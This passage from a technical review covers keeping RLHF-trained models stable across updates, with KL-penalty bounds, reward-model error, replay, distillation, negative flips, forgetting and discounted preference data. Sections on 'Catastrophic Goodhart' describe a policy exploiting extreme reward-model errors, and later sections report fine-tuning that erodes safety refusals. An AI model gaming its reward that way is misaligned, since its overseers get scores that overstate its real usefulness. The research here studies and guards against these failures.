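| 0.01 | 99.8% | 0.03% | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| 0.1 | 64.6% | 31.0% | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| 1 | 51.5% | 48.0% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 50.2% | 49.8% | 0.35 | 0.35 |

As before, the policy matches the split among the judges when β is 1. The bound is almost exact here because the reference policy is neutral and the gap moves from one side of zero to the other. If the reference policy gave response 1 with 99% probability, the same shift at a β of 0.1 would only lower the trained policy's probability of giving it from 99.4% to 97.8%.

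A penalty with a low β therefore does little to limit changes in the policy. With Xu's weight of 0.001 and no rescaling of rewards, an ε of 0.001 allows a change of 46 points, and an ε of 0.01 allows almost any change. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the related point that, with weak regularisation, the policy that training aims for already puts most of its probability on a few responses.

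*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. Two outcomes with rewards of 0.515 and 0.485 would then have probabilities of 51.5% and 48.5%, and a small change in the rewards would change the policy only slightly, even without a KL penalty.

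### From the judges to the policy

For a linear reward model, the previous section gave a limit on how far the weights θ can move when the judgements shift by a total variation distance of τ: at most 2Gτ/λ, where G limits the influence of a single judgement and λ is the regularisation strength. Let D be the largest distance between the features of two responses to the same prompt. No reward gap can then change by more than 2GDτ/λ. Half of this is ε, and putting it into the bound for the policy gives

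total variation between policies ≤ tanh(GDτ / (2λβ))

This is a sensitivity bound for the whole path from people to behaviour, with L = GD/(2λβ). It combines known results in a short calculation and depends on all of their assumptions:

- The reward is linear in features that stay fixed, and both rounds use the same λ.
- Training finds the exact minimum for the reward model and the exact optimum for the policy.
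- The reference policy and β stay the same.
- D covers every response the model could give, including kinds that nobody has judged.
- τ measures the change in the judgements that enter training, including changes in which prompts and pairs people judge.

The last assumption is easy to violate. If a developer keeps the old dataset and replaces 3.5% of the records, τ is at most 0.035. If the developer collects a new sample instead, almost every record is different, and τ can be close to 1 even if public opinion has not changed. The bound then needs an allowance for sampling error.

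In the example, G and D are both 1 and τ is 0.035. With λ at 1 and β at 0.1, the policy moves 7.0 points. With λ at 0.1 and β at 1, it moves only 2.5. The bound is 17.3 points in both cases because it depends only on the product of λ and β. Near an even split, the Bradley-Terry loss already resists changes to the reward gap, and the bound does not account for this. Raising λ therefore adds less stability than the bound implies, while raising β has its full effect. In this example, a developer who can use only one kind of regularisation would do better to raise β.

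Li and colleagues also assume linear rewards and require every feature vector to have length at most C, a constant, so D is at most 2C. If the reward model learns its features anew each round, no such constant carries over from one round to the next. A developer could restore this part of the guarantee by freezing the reward model's features and retraining only its last layer, though this would probably make the model less accurate.

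### Rare prompts and unfamiliar responses

The formula for the best policy applies to each prompt separately, so an ideal policy satisfies the bound on every prompt. Capping the KL divergence averaged over all prompts gives a much weaker guarantee. Suppose the old model refused one type of dangerous request 99% of the time and the new one refuses it 1% of the time. The KL divergence on those requests is 4.5, but if they make up one prompt in a thousand, they add only 0.0045 to the average. Training under an average cap favours such concentrated changes, because reward rises most when the policy changes most on the prompts with the largest reward gaps. An average of 0.01 permits a divergence of 5 on up to 0.2% of prompts, so dangerous requests need a separate limit.

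Unfamiliar responses are another difficulty, because ε must cover the reward change for every possible response and people have judged only a few. A response that the old policy gives once in a million times becomes as likely as all the others together if its reward rises by 13.8β relative to theirs. With β at 0.1, a rise of 1.4 is enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a response with zero probability under the reference policy stays impossible, but language models normally give even very strange text a probability above zero.

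Keeping rewards within a fixed range limits ε. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε can't exceed 1, and with β at 1 the policy can move by at most 46 points. With β at 0.1 the bound is over 99.9 points, so the fixed range alone guarantees almost nothing.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) instead lowers the reward of responses whose reward is uncertain. The method is based on a hypothetical adversary who can lower the reward but is penalised for departing from the current estimate. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, this amounts to subtracting the variance divided by 2β from the mean estimate. The method helps with unfamiliar responses if the variance is higher for them. If the reward models share a mistake, their estimates will be similar, so the variance will be low and the correction too small.

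### Training that stops short of the optimum

All these bounds compare ideal policies, and real training only approximates them. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples responses, scores them and adjusts the policy in many small steps. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) sets out an identity that shows how much the difference matters. In the notation used here, it is

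average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference) = β log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ best policy)

The term β log Z is a constant, so a policy's shortfall on the training objective, divided by β, equals its KL divergence from the best policy. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a distance. If the old and new models each fall short by at most s, their total variation distance is at most

tanh(ε / (2β)) + 2√(s / (2β))

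A shortfall of just 0.01 in each round adds 45 points to the bound when β is 0.1, and 14 points when β is 1. Stopping early may well keep a real model closer to where it started, but the formula for the ideal policy does not guarantee this.

It is also unclear how long training must run to make s small. For linear rewards, Li and colleagues prove that the part of the shortfall due to unfinished training shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4) over T steps of gradient ascent, or T^(−1/8) if each step uses a random batch of data. Halving these bounds takes 16 times as many steps in the first case and 256 times as many in the second. Actual progress may be much faster than these worst-case bounds.

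A KL penalty is meant to stabilise behaviour, but it can destabilise training when the reference policy is very confident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) held a reference policy's average behaviour constant, at 60% of the best possible performance, while reducing its variance. As the variance approached zero, the KL term and the gradients exploded, and training became unstable. The experiment dealt with policies learned from expert demonstrations rather than with language models.

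### When reward errors are extreme

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a more basic failure in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treated the reward as the sum of true usefulness and an error, and asked whether a small KL divergence from the reference policy limits the error. The answer depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

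Suppose that, under the reference policy, the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t². A new policy raises the probability of rewards above 10,000 from one in a hundred million to one in a thousand and otherwise matches the reference. Its average reward rises by at least 10, while its KL divergence from the reference is about 0.011. If the policy instead raises the probability of rewards above a million to one in 100,000, the average again rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.00015. A policy can therefore achieve a very large average reward with almost no KL divergence. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the policy will be no more useful than the reference.

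For such a reward, Z is infinite at every β, so there is no best policy and the tanh bound does not apply. A real model has only finitely many possible responses, which keeps Z finite, but the largest rewards can still account for most of it. If the errors are light-tailed instead, a bounded KL divergence permits only a bounded rise in average reward. If they are also independent of true usefulness, the penalised policy becomes more useful as the penalty weakens.

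Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They used each to score 30,000 random token sequences, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, though Starling's distribution for random text was ambiguous. They then searched for text that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best such text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.026 in average reward, which is a small gain for that much divergence. The results are reassuring about those two models but are weak evidence about today's reward models. Kwa and colleagues also doubted that errors are independent of usefulness in practice.

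*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a related family of measures. The best policy then multiplies the reference probabilities by a power of the reward instead of an exponential, which reduces the influence of extreme values. For a broad class of reward distributions, the paper proves that a fixed limit on the divergence also limits the rise in average reward. This fixes the failure that Kwa and colleagues found, but it does not by itself limit how much successive models differ.

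### Outdated reward models and clipped penalties

The penalty that developers compute also differs from the one in theory. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse two of the differences. Reward shift occurs when a reward model trained on the responses of earlier policies has to score those of a new one. Clipping occurs when developers estimate the KL penalty from the log ratios of sampled responses and cut off values beyond a threshold, because a few extreme values would otherwise make training unstable.

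For a given policy and rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the difference between the score a developer measures and the policy's true score:

error ≤ sampling error + C × reward model error + β × average amount clipped

The reward model error is the root-mean-square error on data like that used to train the reward model. The coverage coefficient C measures how far the current policy has moved from that data. C is 1 if the policy hasn't moved, and it grows quickly when rare responses become common. If one response to a single prompt goes from 1% to 20%, C is 2.2, so a reward model error of 0.05 can distort the score by 0.11. If the response instead goes from 0.1% to 20%, C is 6.4 and the distortion can reach 0.32.

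Preference drift affects this bound through the reward model error, since a model fitted to last quarter's judges will usually be less accurate for this quarter's. Asking the new judges about the current policy's responses addresses both problems. Tang and colleagues do not work out how many new labels that would take. Their bound covers how well a developer can measure one policy and does not limit how far the next policy can be from it.

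They give a rule for choosing the clipping threshold. A low threshold reduces random error but distorts the objective, and collecting more data doesn't remove the distortion. The best compromise is to clip a smaller fraction of the log ratios as the sample grows. With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each and 95% confidence, their formula gives a fraction of about 4.4%.

Clipping also undermines the tanh bound. Once a response's log ratio passes the threshold, its penalty per unit of probability stops growing, and nothing further discourages the policy from concentrating on it. If two responses beyond the threshold are nearly tied, a small change in reward can then abruptly switch the policy from favouring one to favouring the other, as it could with no penalty.

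### What a strong penalty preserves

Raising β makes every bound in this section tighter, but it also keeps more of the reference policy's faults. Suppose the reference policy gives outdated medical advice in 20% of its answers to a question, and 95% of judges now prefer the correct advice. With β at 0.1, the best policy almost never gives the outdated advice. With β at 1, it does so 1.3% of the time. With β at 10, the value that reduced the contested shift between groups A and B to a third of a point, it still does so 15.7% of the time.

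Some faults in the reference policy persist at any β. If two responses have the same reward, the exponential factors cancel, and the trained policy produces them in the same ratio as the reference policy. If the reference policy nearly always illustrates "a doctor" with a man, the trained policy will too, unless the judges' feedback gives the alternative a higher reward.

Ma, Zhang and Sugiyama (2015), in *Online Markov decision processes with policy iteration*, found a similar trade-off in an algorithm for rewards that change over time. The algorithm is guaranteed to keep up with the best fixed policy of a given type only if policies of that type respond weakly enough to change. They remark that the best policy of that type performs worse as this response gets weaker.

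For small shifts, the cost of staying put is modest. By the identity for unfinished training, a developer who skips an update loses β times the KL divergence between the old policy and the new best one, which is at most

ε² / (2β)

This loss is measured by the penalised objective under the new rewards. In the two-group example with β = 0.1, the limit is 0.025 and the actual loss is 0.024. Halving the shift would reduce the limit to a quarter of its value.

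Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, give a more general reason why a regularised policy is robust to changes in reward. They prove that such a policy is also optimal for a worst-case reward, chosen by an adversary whose penalty grows as that reward departs further from the original. This protects performance against moderate changes in reward. The protection is weak when the reward for a response has changed drastically because the old answer has become wrong, as with the medical advice. A developer can remove the outdated answer from the reference policy by replacing that policy with a corrected model, but each replacement also gives later updates a new starting point from which to move.

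## Limiting change across a series of updates

A KL penalty limits how far one round of training moves a model from its reference policy. Over many rounds, the total change depends on whether the developer keeps the same reference policy or replaces it with the latest release each time.

### Fixed and resetting references

With a fixed reference, each new ideal policy is the reference multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled, where r is the current reward. Earlier rewards have no effect, so the ideal policy stays the same if the judges' preferences do.

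If the reference resets to the latest release, each update multiplies that release by exp(r/β) again. After n updates on the same reward, the policy is proportional to

reference × exp(r/β)ⁿ = reference × exp(r / (β/n))

so n updates with KL weight β have the same effect as one update with weight β/n. Twenty updates with β at 1 are equivalent to one with β at 0.05.

In the invented example with groups A and B, 51.5% of judgements favour response 1 when A's share is 45%. Assume that nobody's preferences change, β is 1 and the starting policy is neutral. With a fixed reference, every release gives response 1 in 51.5% of cases. With a resetting reference, the figure rises from 51.5% after one update to 76.9% after 20 and 95.3% after 50.

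A resetting reference also makes the model slow to follow a real shift in preferences. When the rewards differ from round to round, their exponents add up, so the policy depends on the sum of all past rewards, however old. Suppose A's share falls to 40% after those 20 updates. The next release gives response 1 in 48.0% of cases with a fixed reference, but in 75.4% with a resetting one. The model with the resetting reference then needs another 14 updates to return to an even split, which takes three and a half years if the company retrains every three months.

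Doubling β at every update would keep the accumulated effect finite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on never exceeds 2, but later feedback would soon have almost no influence. A reference that stays fixed for years preserves outdated answers.

### Adding up small changes

An update budget is the largest behaviour change that a developer allows in one update or over a stated period. Total variation distance is a suitable measure of this change because it obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance from the first release to the last is never more than the sum of the distances between successive releases. Twenty updates of at most 0.02 each can therefore change behaviour by at most 0.40 in total.

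The total change reaches 0.40 only if all twenty updates push in the same direction, for example by raising a response's probability from 30% to 70% in steps of two percentage points. If each step went up or down at random, the typical change after twenty updates would be 0.02 × √20, or about 0.09, so steady drift uses up a cumulative budget much faster than noise does.

A developer can also limit each release's distance from a fixed reference. If every release stays within R of the reference, any two releases are at most 2R apart, because the route between them through the reference is at most that long. With R at 0.05, no two releases can differ by more than 0.10, even after a hundred updates. The developer can enforce this limit by rejecting any candidate that lies too far from the reference, without using the reference in training. A limit on each step is still useful, because two consecutive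 releases on opposite sides of the reference could differ by as much as 2R.

KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so the divergences of separate updates can add up to less than the divergence between the first and last releases. Raising a response's probability from 50% to 60% gives a KL divergence of 0.020, and raising it from 60% to 70% gives 0.022. These add up to 0.042, but the divergence from 50% straight to 70% is 0.082. Since KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, splitting the same change into more steps widens the gap. Over twenty equal steps from 30% to 70%, the separate divergences add up to about 0.017, while the last release's divergence from the first is 0.34. A developer who added up the logged KL divergence of each update would therefore underestimate the total by a factor of about twenty. The developer could instead use Pinsker's inequality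 to convert each entry into a limit on total variation distance, then add those limits. If no update has a KL divergence above κ, n updates move the policy by at most n√(κ/2) in total variation distance.

### Clipped updates

Training itself can limit how far each update moves the policy. A trust region is a neighbourhood of the current policy that an update should not leave. PPO approximates one by clipping. It saves a snapshot of the policy before each batch of updates and tracks the ratio of each sampled response's current probability to its probability under the snapshot. Once this ratio differs from 1 by more than a chosen clip range c, in the direction that training favours, moving it further does not improve the objective.

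If the ratio for every possible response stayed within c of 1, each batch would move the policy by a total variation distance of at most c/2, or 0.075 when c is 0.15. But the snapshot resets with every batch, so the limits add up. After 14 batches their sum exceeds 1, the largest possible total variation distance, so it no longer restricts how far the policy can move.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, combine clipping with a fixed reference for training on recorded preferences. The method scores each response with DPO's formula for the reward, without the constant term: h = β log(policy / reference). It works in four steps:

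1. It computes a margin for each pair of responses: ratio × h for the chosen response, minus ratio × h for the rejected one.
2. It computes the margin again with both ratios clipped.
3. It trains the policy to increase the smaller of the two margins.
4. It adds a KL penalty for departing from the fixed reference.

Clipping is meant to limit each update, and the KL penalty to limit the accumulated change.

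On the small model GPT-2, the method ended with a KL divergence of 0.87 per token from the reference, compared with 1.13 for DPO. A variant that measures rewards against the batch average ended at 0.41. In a separate test, removing the KL penalty raised the divergence only from 0.79 to 0.92. Removing the clipping raised it to about 61. But the divergence also passed 60 with clipping when training used five gradient steps per batch instead of three, so clipping did not guarantee a limit. Going by the formula, this may be because the clipped margin still contains h, which keeps rising as the policy moves, so clipping weakens the push for further change without ending it. The tests used only 400 training pairs per dataset and models of up to a billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about commercial systems.

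Clipping also acts only on responses in the data. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, trained a small model with DPO on five correct and five incorrect answers to 11 × 12. The correct answers became more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, as intended, but the answer that had been most likely before training, which was in neither set, also became more likely. They prove that a DPO step raises the probability of the chosen response only relative to the rejected one, so both can lose probability to a response that nobody judged.

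Raising the KL weight, β, does not reliably limit change in this kind of training. A higher β means less change for an ideal policy. Yet when Liu and colleagues raised β from 0.05 to 0.5 in their method, the KL divergence from the reference rose from 0.8 to 1.2, and *Value Drifts* reports larger shifts at higher β for ordinary DPO. This may be because β also scales how strongly each comparison changes the model, and real training stops well before reaching the ideal policy. A developer should measure the resulting change instead of inferring it from β.

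### Replaying earlier preferences

Replay mixes some old feedback into each new round of training so that the model does not lose what it learned from that feedback. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) keep a buffer of past comparisons and train on it together with the new data. After each task, they add a random 20% of that task's data to the buffer, dropping the oldest entries when it is full.

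They also change the DPO loss to put less weight on comparisons the model already gets right. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of p, they multiply the loss by (1 − p)². This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.9, so training concentrates on new or forgotten preferences.

A final step edits the weight changes from the new task before adding them to the model. It first discards small components as noise. Then it splits the rest into a part along the directions of earlier updates, which it halves, and a part at right angles to them.

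Li and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in turn on six preference datasets covering instructions, helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. They measured backward transfer, the average change in score on earlier tasks from the end of training on each task to the end of the series. A language model judged the answers.

| Method | Backward transfer (points) | Final average score |
|---|---|---|
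| Sequential fine-tuning | −9.2 | 39.7 |
| Penalty on changing important weights (EWC) | −11.8 | 46.2 |
| Plain replay | −6.7 | 49.1 |
| LifeAlign | +1.3 | 57.4 |
| Training on all six tasks at once | – | 57.0 |

Most of the reduction in forgetting came from the editing step. Adding only this step to replay brought backward transfer to almost zero, while adding only the new loss brought it to −4.5. Some forgetting remained with Mistral-7B, where LifeAlign's backward transfer was −1.7.

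These results concern preferences about different subjects. Preference drift often means that people change their answer to an old question, and in that case the editing step could weaken the update the developer wants. An update that reverses an earlier one lies along the same line but points the opposite way, so the method would halve it. Replay also slows such a change. If the two-group example included one old judgement for every five new ones, the preference probability would fall from 51.5% to 48.6% instead of 48.0%. *Beyond Static Models* also lists storage and privacy as drawbacks of keeping raw feedback.

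### Matching the old model's answers

Distillation needs no old feedback, only the old model. It trains the new model on a mixture of two targets:

(1 − α) × loss on the new labels + α × loss on the old model's predictions

*Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) explains that this is equivalent to minimising the loss on the labels while capping churn, the share of cases where the prediction changes. The weight α sets how tight the cap is.

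Suppose the old model gives an answer 50% of the time and 70% of new judgements favour it. With α at 0.8, a model that fits the mixture perfectly moves to 54%. If the judgements stay at 70% and the developer distils each model from the previous release, the gap between the model and the judgements shrinks by a fifth at every update, from 20 points to about 2 after ten. Distillation therefore spreads the change over time but does not cap the total. A constant α also does not set a constant budget for each update. The first step here is 4 points, and keeping it to 2 would require an α of 0.9.

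Many studies of churn count only negative flips, cases the old model got right and the updated one gets wrong. Adam and colleagues found that some were impossible to avoid even while training a single small image classifier. They chose each training step so that, to a first approximation, it didn't raise the loss on any of 1,000 training images. The classifier still went from right to wrong on some images, partly because the correct answer's probability can rise while another answer's rises faster and overtakes it. They propose keeping both models and using the new one's prediction only where it is more confident than the old one. This can't produce more negative flips than using the new model alone, but it requires running both models.

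In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) measured negative flips in language models. They fine-tuned old and new versions of Llama, Vicuna and Phi for the same tasks and compared their answers case by case. Flip rates exceeded 60% in some updates, but the highest rates seem to come from summarisation, where any drop in a word-overlap score counted as a flip. Rates for multiple-choice and mathematics questions were mostly between 2% and 12%, which is still a lot when average accuracy hardly changes. From Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy on the HellaSwag test of language understanding rose from 72.7% to 72.9%, yet 10.3% of all answers went from right to wrong.

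One way to limit change between updates is to train a compatibility adapter, a small set of extra weights for the new model. The adapter starts as a copy of the new model's task adapter and trains on the task data one token at a time. It learns to match the new model's probabilities where it predicts the correct token and the old model's where it doesn't, so that remaining mistakes are familiar to users.

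| Task | Update | Negative flips | With adapter | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Llama 1 to 2 | 10.3% | 6.1% | −41% |
| HellaSwag | Phi 1.5 to 2 | 3.1% | 3.3% | +8% |
| School mathematics | Llama 1 to 2 | 8.5% | 7.6% | −11% |
| School mathematics | Phi 1.5 to 2 | 5.9% | 4.2% | −29% |
| Summarisation | Llama 1 to 2 | 49.0% | 41.2% | −16% |
| Summarisation | Phi 1.5 to 2 | 54.7% | 39.7% | −27% |

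Echterhoff and colleagues found that the adapter helped most when the two versions were about equally accurate. Part of the benefit may come from higher accuracy rather than greater consistency, because a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to flip. On HellaSwag, the adapter raised Llama 2's accuracy to 79.5%.

The definition of a negative flip also assumes that the correct answer stays the same. If the test set still lists last year's medical advice as correct, each answer that a model updates to this year's advice will count as a negative flip. Developers need to update the labels before they set a limit on the flip rate.

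### KL divergence and forgetting

A budget should also protect abilities that no one thought to test. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measurement that predicts how much a model forgets when it learns something new. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they compared supervised fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks. Models trained with reinforcement learning lost much less of their earlier ability than fine-tuned models that were equally good at the new task.

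To find out why, they built a small version of the problem. They trained a network to sort pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as odd or even, where any odd digit counted as a correct label for an odd one. Further training on the digits then made it forget the clothing. The KL divergence between the old and new models on the digits, weighted by the old model's probabilities, predicted forgetting best, explaining 96% of the variation. Weighted by the new model's probabilities, as in the RLHF penalty, it explained 93%. Total variation explained 80%, and measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. Total variation is easier to add up across updates, but KL divergence may give better warning of lost abilities.

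Reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its starting point because it trains on the model's own answers. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Rewarding correctness raises both correct answers in proportion, to 75% and 25%, with a KL divergence of 0.92 in the RLHF order. Fine-tuning on examples that contain only the rarer answer raises that answer to 100%, with a divergence of 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards finds the policy closest to the starting point, measured by this divergence, among those that are always correct.

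They then tested the explanation by running supervised fine-tuning on the digit labels that achieved perfect accuracy with the least KL divergence. The resulting model forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that KL divergence matters more than the algorithm, at least in the small network. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and nobody can fully explain why a shift on one task damages others. The measure is practical because a developer can compute it on the training prompts, without a list of everything the model should retain.

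### The stage that sets a model's values

Supervised fine-tuning also seems to do more than preference training to set the opinions a model expresses. *Value Drifts* followed Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through both stages. At regular intervals, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, sampled five answers per question and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

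Fine-tuning changed a model's answers about immigration very differently depending on the dataset, though neither dataset was designed to teach opinions. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. The data had similar leanings, with 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca supportive.

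Preference training on the UltraFeedback dataset then moved most stance probabilities by 0.13 or less, though one method, SimPO, raised the probability of a supportive stance on climate change by 0.27. Most shifts were small because the chosen and rejected answers in such datasets mostly take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. The researchers tested this explanation with 9,453 synthetic pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was always the chosen one, DPO raised the probability of a supportive stance on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO left it unchanged, probably because of its KL penalty.

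A developer with an update budget has to apply it to the change between one finished release and the next, because limiting change during reinforcement learning is not enough. The KL penalty usually takes the fine-tuned model as its reference, so it is zero at the start of reinforcement learning, however much fine-tuning has changed the model. A fine-tuning shift of 0.38 is nineteen times a budget of 0.02. That shift was measured from a raw pretrained model, and fine-tuning an existing release would probably change less, but the penalty would not count the change in either case.

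There is similar evidence from much larger models. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On tests of refusals, ethical dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks, these models scored much like the production versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The researchers had not expected this and caution that it may not hold for other model families. The fine-tuning stage is also hard to control. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that removing examples of unwanted behaviour from the data often works surprisingly poorly.

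### Drifting back towards pretraining

Successive updates may also move a model in the same direction without anyone intending it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that further fine-tuning tends to return aligned models to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, which they call elasticity. Treating training as data compression, they prove under idealised assumptions that when new data disturbs a model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. Because the pretraining dataset is far larger than the alignment dataset, the model loses its fit to the alignment data faster. In their experiments, performance fell quickly and then levelled off near the pretraining distribution, and the effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data.

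If this holds over a long series of updates, their effects on safety behaviour will not cancel like random steps. The total change could be closer to the worst case of 0.40 than to 0.09.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, asked which training examples cause the reversion. From 15,000 harmless instructions, they selected sets of 3,000, either at random or by how strongly each example would change the model's weights (its gradient). Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct complied with 2.1% of a set of harmful requests before training, 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% after training on a random selection, and 5.8% after training on examples with medium gradients. In a Llama model, the large-gradient examples also left behaviour closer to the pretrained model and further from the aligned one, as elasticity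 predicts. Many of the large-gradient examples asked for very short answers where the model would normally write long ones, so format may explain part of the effect.

Bach and colleagues aim to keep the cumulative loss of safety, relative to the original model, below a set amount at every step. Their safety measure takes too much computation to use throughout training and has no usable gradient, so they filter out the large-gradient examples instead. This is a drawback when preferences drift, because gradients tend to be largest where the desired answer differs most from the model's own, and those examples are often the ones that record a change in preference.

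## Following a shift or preparing for it: discounted feedback and robust training

Replay, distillation and data filters all slow a model's response to new feedback, including feedback that reflects a change the model should follow. A developer can instead give recent judgements more weight, so that the model follows a shift at a chosen speed, or train the model in advance to perform acceptably for a range of populations. A developer can also store each user's preferences separately and leave the shared model unchanged.

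### Discounting old judgements

Non-stationary DPO (Son et al., ICML 2025) lets rewards depend on time. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B in period t still follows the Bradley-Terry formula, but the reward gap is r(A, t) − r(B, t).

The developer wants the rewards that hold now, but most of the data come from earlier periods. Non-stationary DPO fits one set of current rewards to all the data and reduces the influence of older judgements:

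loss = sum over judgements of γ^age × (−log of the probability the model gives to the recorded choice)

The age of a judgement is the number of periods since someone made it, with 0 for the latest period. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and the method approaches ordinary DPO as γ approaches 1. As in DPO, the method computes rewards from the policy itself, so a developer only needs a date for each comparison and a value for γ.

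For a single pair of responses, minimising this loss makes the model's probability of preferring one response equal to the weighted share of judgements that favour it, where each month's judgements count γ times as much as the next month's.

### Speed against stability

Suppose a company collects 500 judgements of one pair every month, and the preference probability has been rising by one percentage point a month for a long time. A judgement k months old is k points out of date. The estimate therefore lags behind the current preference by one point for each month of the data's weighted average age, which is γ/(1 − γ) months. The lag is 9 points when γ is 0.9 and 1 point when γ is 0.5.

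A lower γ also makes the estimate noisier, because fewer judgements count. Near an even split, the standard error is

√(0.25/500 × (1 − γ)/(1 + γ))

or 0.5 points with γ at 0.9 and 1.3 points with γ at 0.5.

| Discount γ | Lag (points) | Standard error (points) | Largest possible move in a month (points) | Months until a new preference has half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 50 | 1 |
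| 0.8 | 4 | 0.7 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.5 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.4 | 5 | 14 |

At this speed of drift, a discount of 0.5 is close to the best choice. Its typical error, counting both lag and noise, is 1.6 points, compared with 9 points for 0.9. Using no discount is worse still, because the lag reaches 11.5 points after two years of data and keeps growing as the drift continues. If preferences moved by only a tenth of a point a month, 0.9 would do better than 0.5, with a typical error of 1.0 points against 1.3. The best discount therefore depends on how fast preferences are changing, which a developer rarely knows in advance.

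Each month's estimate is γ times the previous one plus (1 − γ) times the share in the new judgements. The previous estimate and the new share both lie between 0 and 1, so the estimate can move by at most 1 − γ in a month. With γ at 0.9, even unanimous judgements move it by no more than 10 points. An organised group that supplied a fifth of one month's judgements could move it by at most 2 points, or by up to 10 with γ at 0.5.

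The drawback of discounted feedback is that the system responds slowly to sudden, lasting changes. After m months of a new preference, the new judgements have 1 − γ^m of the total weight. With γ at 0.9, that is 47% after six months and 52% after seven.

A discount limits how far the estimate can move in any one month, but it does not cap the total change. After two years, the new preference has 92% of the weight. The policy can also move much further than the estimate. If a unanimous month raises the estimate from 50% to 55%, a policy with a neutral reference goes from 50% to 55% when the KL weight β is 1, and to 88% when β is 0.1.

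A simpler alternative is a sliding window, which weights a fixed number of recent months equally and drops everything older. A 19-month window has the same lag and standard error as discounting with a γ of 0.9, but it takes ten months to give a new preference half the weight, compared with seven for discounting. The window's average can also shift when current feedback hasn't changed, because an unusual month drops out 19 months later.

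### What the error bound covers

The theory behind non-stationary DPO does not assume any particular pattern of drift. Son and colleagues consider rewards that are linear in fixed features and let θ_t be the best weights in period t. They assume only that the total distance these weights travel is limited:

‖θ_2 − θ_1‖ + ‖θ_3 − θ_2‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_(T−1)‖ ≤ B

They call B the variation budget. It allows one large jump or many small steps. It describes how much people's preferences change, whereas an update budget limits how much the model changes.

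Their bound on the error in the learned weights has a learning part and a tracking part. Learning error comes from having a finite random sample. Tracking error arises because old judgements reflect old preferences, and its bound is proportional to B/(1 − γ)^1.5, which makes it about 11 times as large with γ at 0.9 as with γ at 0.5. Lowering γ reduces tracking error but leaves fewer judgements to learn from. To balance the two, Son and colleagues set γ to 1 − √(B/(dT)), where d is the number of features and T the number of periods. The learned policy's average reward then falls short of the best policy's by at most roughly

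d × √B / n^(1/4)

where n is the number of comparisons. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many comparisons.

The formula for γ requires B, so the developer must know roughly how much preferences have changed before choosing γ. The bound also requires data from every period. If preferences keep moving at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to the length of the record, so a longer record doesn't improve the guarantee. The same is true in the example with 500 judgements a month, where steady drift leaves a permanent lag however many years of data the company has.

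### Tests with simulated shifts

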